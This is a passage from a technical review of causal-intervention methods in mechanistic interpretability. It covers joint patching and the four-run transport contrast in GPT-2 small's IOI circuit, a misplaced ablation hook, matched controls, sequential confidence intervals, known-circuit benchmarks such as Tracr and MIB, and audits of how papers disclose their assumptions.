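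The classical estimators don't fill these gaps either. Even a perfect instrument for head 9.9 would give only that head's effect and wouldn't show whether the IOI circuit is complete. The estimators would be more useful to someone who had only stored activations and outputs and couldn't run the model. That person would have to estimate effects from observational data, as epidemiologists do, but with far less overlap than patient data has.

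## Joint patching, matched controls and known circuits

A researcher who can run the network can make two edits together and measure their joint effect instead of estimating it, but circuit explanations often rest on edits to one component at a time. The researcher can also run other checks, such as repeating an ablation on a thousand random sets of heads or testing a method on a network whose circuit is already known.

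### Clamping and the four-run contrast

A factorial design tests every combination of settings. Two components that can each be clean or replaced give four combinations. If A feeds B, replacing A also changes B's output. To test "A replaced, B clean", the experimenter therefore has to clamp B, which means overwriting its output with the value it had on the clean run.

Let Y(u, v) be the output when A's value is u and B's is v, with 0 standing for each component's clean value. Kadu and colleagues compute

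T(u, v) = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

and call it the four-point transport contrast. The first two terms give the effect of replacing B after A has changed. The last two subtract the effect of replacing B while A is clean. If T is 0, B's measured effect carries over to the changed A.

The two rival formulas that agreed on every single-site patch give different values of T. Under the first formula, the four outputs, in the order of the equation, are 8, 5, 6 and 3, so T = 8 − 5 − 6 + 3 = 0. Under the second, they are 7, 1, 6 and 3, so T = 7 − 1 − 6 + 3 = 3. Patching one component at a time supplies only the 6 and the 3, which are the same under both formulas.

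An ordinary patch of A, which lets B recompute, can't replace the clamped run. It gives 9 under both formulas, so the first contrast would become 8 − 9 − 6 + 3 = −4, even though that formula only adds a and b. The −4 arises because changing A normally moves B from 2 to 6, and this part of A's effect disappears when the experimenter sets B directly. Vaidyanathan and colleagues let the later head recompute when they measured interactions between pairs of heads, so their figures include signals passing from one head to the other as well as any interaction in how later layers combine the two outputs.

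### The transport contrast in the IOI circuit

Kadu and colleagues paired each of the four S-Inhibition Heads (as A) with each of the three Name Movers (as B) in GPT-2 small. For each of the 12 pairs, they set the two heads' outputs to 256 combinations of replacement values. They did this on three base prompts, for 36 runs in total, and analysed the 31 runs that had no errors and enough variation in the output to be informative.

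In the median run, the root mean square of T was 0.00709 logits, or 2.62% of the Name Mover's typical effect. Reusing a Name Mover's measured effect after changing an S-Inhibition Head would therefore cause only a small error on average. The error could be much larger for individual combinations. The largest T within a run was typically 17.4% of the usual effect, and the largest overall was about 0.30 logits, nearly as big as a typical effect (0.32).

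The small T shows only that the later layers come close to adding the two outputs together. The S-Inhibition Heads may still influence the Name Movers, because Kadu and colleagues set the Name Mover's output themselves, which blocks any such influence on it.

They also checked whether single-site data could predict T. A cubic formula fitted to those data had a median error of 7.45 logits, while predicting 0 every time would have given an error of 0.010. Running the two missing combinations was simpler and far more accurate than using the formula.

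Kadu and colleagues then preregistered a replication on 24 new prompts, three from each of eight templates. They required the root mean square of T to be below 0.10 logits and below 1% of the Name Mover's swing, the full range of its effect across the tested values. Both criteria held in all eight templates. The first was easy to meet because the limit was more than ten times the original result. The second is more informative, but 1% of the swing is about 6.5% of the Name Mover's usual effect, since the swing was typically 6.5 times that effect.

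A third criterion compared the S-Inhibition Heads with four control heads in layers 0 to 3 that have no claimed role in the task. For the comparison to count, at least 90% of the contrasts in each group had to exceed ten times the rounding noise, which Kadu and colleagues measured by repeating the runs with a different batch size. All 281 contrasts for the published pairs exceeded this threshold, but only 111 of the 268 control contrasts did. The comparison is therefore unresolved, and under the registered rule the whole result remains exploratory. The median control contrast was about a fiftieth of the median for the published pairs, which suggests a real difference. But even a clear difference might be due to depth rather than the heads' roles, because the S-Inhibition Heads are in layers 7 and 8.

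### How the cost grows

Each T takes two runs beyond those needed for single-site patching. This is manageable for the 325 pairs formed by the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, but running all 2²⁶ on-off combinations of the heads is not. Using more than two settings per component requires even more runs. If the output is a cubic function of the components' values, a grid with four values per component is enough to determine it, which takes 4² = 16 runs for two components and 4⁵ = 1,024 for five.

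Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, tested all 1,024 on/off combinations of ten IOI heads, using mean ablation as the "off" setting. This gives each head's contribution to the logit difference in all 512 settings of the other nine.

| Head | Group | Single-head score | Lowest contribution | Highest contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | −0.05 | −0.27 | 0.53 |
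| 9.6 | Name Mover | 0.15 | −1.21 | 0.19 |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | 0.47 | 0.32 | 1.82 |
| 4.11 | Previous Token | −0.02 | −0.04 | 0.44 |

Heads 9.9 and 4.11 seem to have no effect when tested one at a time, but in some settings each adds about half a logit. These ranges need cautious reading because the lowest and highest of 512 numbers are almost bound to be far apart, and a network with most of these heads ablated is operating very differently from normal.

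The results for pairs are easier to interpret. Duplicate Token Head 3.0 and Induction Head 5.5 could partly replace each other and never strengthened each other. This fits Wang and colleagues' account, in which duplicate token heads and induction heads supply the same repetition signal by different routes.

Measuring every pair of components can still miss an interaction among three. Suppose Y is 1 when an odd number of the three components are on, and 0 otherwise. The four-run contrast for any two of them is −2 when the third is off and +2 when it is on, so it averages to 0 across the third component's two states. Aghilar and colleagues prove that several standard pairwise scores are 0 in this case, although switching any component always changes the output.

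For larger sets, they sample combinations instead of running them all. The sample may miss the setting in which a component helps least, so the component's guaranteed contribution tends to look larger than it is.

Comparisons between designs can also mislead when the designs use different edit ranges. In Kadu and colleagues' first comparison, joint patching seemed to test at least one difference between hypotheses less well than single-site patching in 105 of 185 runs. However, their single-site edits went up to 1.5 times the distance from the clean value to the donor's, while their joint edits stopped at the donor's value. When they gave both designs the same range, the number fell to 9 runs.

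### Hooks that edit the wrong numbers

None of these designs helps if the code edits something other than the intended head. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) reports such an error in existing code for ablating heads in GPT-2 small. The code's hook, a function that intercepts and changes a network's values during a run, was in the wrong place.

An attention layer first lines up the outputs of its heads in one long vector. It then multiplies this vector by a projection matrix, which spreads every head's contribution across the output channels. Suppose two heads output h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 1, and the projection produces

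(h₁ + h₂, h₁ − h₂) = (4, 2)

Ablating the first head before the projection gives (1, −1). Zeroing the first channel after the projection removes only part of each head's contribution and gives (0, 2).

The faulty code zeroed a head-sized block of channels after the projection had mixed them. Huang compared it with a correct version on a copying task, where the model sees four words, then the first three again, and must predict the fourth. Across GPT-2 small's 144 heads, the effects measured by the two versions had a correlation of r = 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. On the smaller DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001.

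Huang's code includes a software test that exposes the mistake by checking that the hook zeroes only the chosen head's part of the projection's input. More prompts would not have exposed it, because the wrong edit damages the network as consistently as the right one. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a transformer for tabular data, also patches heads before the projection.

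### Floors, ceilings and matched controls

After correcting the hook, Huang chose a measure of the damage caused by ablation. GPT-2 small gets 99.5% of the copying prompts right and 0.0% of a set of simple additions. Ablation can't lower an accuracy of zero, and when accuracy is near 100%, it can make the model much less confident without changing its answers. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the correct answer, which averaged −0.83 for copying and −7.44 for addition and can still fall in both.

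Huang ranked the heads on 100 copying prompts and tested the top five on another 100. The five were 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0. Ablating them one at a time lowered the log-probability by an average of 0.412 on the held-out prompts. Huang compared this with two controls:

- 1,000 random sets of five heads, which averaged 0.029
- 1,000 sets with the same number of heads from each layer, excluding the chosen five, which averaged 0.051

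No control set reached 0.412, so p was about 0.001 for both. Layer matching is worthwhile because four of the five heads are in the first two layers, where damage can spread through most of the network.

Passing these controls is less impressive than the p-value suggests. Huang had picked the top five of 144 heads, and the ranking was nearly the same in both halves of the data (rank correlation 0.974), so the five were almost certain to beat random sets. The test shows that their large effects weren't due to chance, but every figure comes from ablating one head at a time, so it doesn't show what the five heads do together.

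Huang then ran a harder test of whether the damage was specific to copying, subtracting each head's effect on addition from its effect on copying. The difference averaged 0.139 for the five heads and 0.011 for random sets (p = 0.078). In a larger rerun with 500 examples, which Huang had committed to in advance, the difference shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). The claim of task specificity therefore failed for GPT-2 small, although the heads chosen in DistilGPT2 passed the same test (p = 0.001).

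Addition is also a weak comparison task because GPT-2 small can't do it, so there is presumably no working addition circuit for an ablation to damage. A second task that the model does well would be more informative. Surprisingly, none of the IOI circuit's Induction Heads is among the five, even though induction heads are known for continuing repeated sequences. Zero ablation may have favoured heads with large constant outputs, as it did with Yavuz's neurons. Huang acknowledges not trying mean or resample ablation.

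*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, uses one set of prompt pairs to rank the heads, a second to test how many to patch, and a third to get the final result in a single run. The study repeats every patch on the same number of randomly chosen heads.

### Guarantees about sampling error

Researchers often stop collecting results once they look convincing, which makes ordinary confidence intervals too optimistic. Amir Asiaee's *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (UAI 2026) gives intervals that account for this. The method first fixes the estimand, the average score over a stated distribution of prompts and edits. For the IOI task, the score is the patching effect, clipped to the range 0 to 1.

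With 95% probability, the intervals contain the true average at every stage of the experiment. After 2,000 prompts, a standard bound for a fixed sample size gives ±0.030, while the simplest version that allows repeated checks gives ±0.070. A better version narrows this to about ±0.005. It is based on an imaginary gambler who bets against each possible value of the average, starting with one unit of money for each. If a value is correct, the gambler can't expect to profit by betting against it, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. The method rules out a value once the gambler reaches 20 units by betting against it.

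A researcher can also focus on edits that seem likely to fail, and keep the claim the same by weighting the results. If the researcher tests an edit twice as often as the stated distribution requires, each result for that edit gets half the weight.

The guarantee covers only the stated average. Asiaee restored the clean outputs of 13 heads in corrupted IOI runs and certified an average recovery of at least 0.95 after 357 prompts. Asiaee also certified this bound for the three Name Movers alone, after 840 prompts. This doesn't show that the three heads are the whole circuit, because their clean outputs already include what the earlier heads computed.

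The certificate also depends on how strong the edits are. In a digit classifier, one pruned network agreed with the original on 99% of tests when each retained neuron had a 10% chance of taking its value from another image. When the chance was 50%, agreement fell to 69%. Each figure is correct for its own distribution of edits. Asiaee accepts that the method solves an estimation problem, not an identification problem. A researcher who scans 144 heads and reports the best one must also divide the 5% error allowance among all 144.

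### Networks with known circuits

A researcher can test a circuit-finding method directly on a network whose circuit is known. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, and the InterpBench repository contains 129 programs compiled this way.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction effect (INT) in all 129 Tracr models. In 99 of them, it was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of prompts. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so an interaction can occur only if one operation uses both the patched component and something else that differs between the prompts, for instance when it compares two counts.

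These networks are therefore an easy test. A method that ignores interactions can do well on most of them and still give wrong results on GPT-2 small, where a negative INT hides most of the strongest Name Mover's effect.

The MIB benchmark of Mueller and colleagues uses a network trained to implement a known IOI circuit. On this network, MIB scores a method by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen edge in the circuit above a randomly chosen edge outside it. For four ordinary language models, whose true circuits are unknown, MIB measures faithfulness instead. It averages the gap between the circuit's behaviour and the full model's over circuits that keep between 0.1% and 100% of the edges.

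| Method | Known circuit (1 is best) | GPT-2 small on IOI (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching, one edge at a time | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Gradient estimate of the same effects | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Gradient estimate averaged over several steps | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Mask learned over all edges together | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Similarity of vectors, without intervention | 0.71 | 0.28 |

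Exact patching did best on GPT-2 small and worst on the known circuit, where it scored 0.28, below a random ranking. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because they used fewer prompts for this method, which is slow, and because it tests each edge separately. Neither reason fully explains the result, since too few prompts should pull the score towards 0.5 rather than below it, and the gradient methods also score each edge separately. With only one network with a known circuit, it's hard to tell whether the result would recur.

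The good result on GPT-2 small doesn't generalize either. On the same task in Qwen-2.5, exact patching scored 0.49, while the best gradient method scored 0.01. A high faithfulness score on a model whose circuit is unknown therefore can't replace a test with a known answer.

The benchmark's second track tests how well methods locate a concept inside a layer's activations. DAS did best, and SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons. The scores measure agreement with an algorithm that Mueller and colleagues proposed, so this track has no known answer either.

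### Stating the assumptions

Researchers can use known circuits to test a method, but not to confirm a particular claim about GPT-2 or a larger model. Such claims still depend on the assumptions that Lin and Liu want researchers to disclose. The usual failure, which they call validation-metric substitution, is to offer a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions that connect the two.

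In Lin and Liu's audit of ten papers, a single coder found this in five and partly in three. The other two papers were critiques of existing methods. In their abstract-based audit of 30 papers, they counted it in 19 or 26, depending on how they resolved disagreements between the two coders.

The coders agreed only 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, a kappa of 0.26 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa was 0.43 for metric substitution. Lin and Liu argue that the disagreement supports their case because it shows how hard the assumptions are to find. It could equally mean that the categories are vague, or that an abstract is the wrong place to look.

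At least one judgement in the smaller audit is questionable. The coder recorded no falsifiability test for the IOI paper, but Wang and colleagues tested their circuit for completeness and reported that it failed. That test checks one of the assumptions Lin and Liu list, that the circuit accounts for all causal pathways. Lin and Liu chose their papers deliberately and don't present the counts as estimates for the whole field. The audits are reasonable evidence that papers rarely set out their assumptions in one place, but weak evidence about how often researchers fail to test them.

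The proposed norm has five parts:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that identifies the effect.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing them.
4. For each core assumption, report a test or a sensitivity analysis, or state what finding would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails.

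Lin and Liu accept that such sections could become boilerplate. The fourth part is the best protection against this, particularly if reviewers insist on an actual test. Kadu and colleagues come close to a model for this kind of disclosure. They list each of their main claims as proved, exploratory, replicated, unresolved or failed, including two registered hypotheses that didn't meet their criteria.

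### Which design detects which failure

| Failure | Design that detects it | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| A shared upstream signal makes an idle component correlate with the output | Set the component directly and leave its neighbours alone | Other signals inside the same edit |
| The edit changes several signals | Use donor prompts that change one signal at a time | Signals nobody thought to vary |
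| The code edits the wrong numbers | Test that only the named head's output changes, before the projection | A wrong label for the right head |
| The effect travels by a different route | Knock out the edge, or clamp the component in between | Routes through components that still recompute |
| The effect depends on other components | Run the four-run contrast, or a factorial design for a small group | Interactions among larger groups |
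| Other components compensate for an ablation | Compare the direct effect with the fall in output, and ablate suspected backups together | Backups outside the ablated group |
| Zero ablation removes a constant | Use values from other prompts for the same task | Information that all those prompts share |
| The edit creates an unnatural state | Compare active units before and after, and vary the size of the edit | Changes that appear only in untested contexts |
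| Rival mechanisms fit every result | Make a joint edit on which their predictions differ | Rivals nobody has proposed |
| Accuracy is at its floor or ceiling | Use log-probability or the logit difference | Behaviour that the chosen score doesn't measure |
| The chosen heads owe their large effects to luck | Use held-out prompts and matched random heads | General damage to the model |
| The damage isn't specific to the task | Repeat the ablation on another task the model does well | Other tasks that use the same heads |
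| The researcher stops when the results look good | Use intervals that stay valid under repeated checking | An estimand that doesn't match the claim |
| The circuit-finding method is unreliable | Test it on known circuits, including some with interactions | Differences between those networks and ordinary language models |
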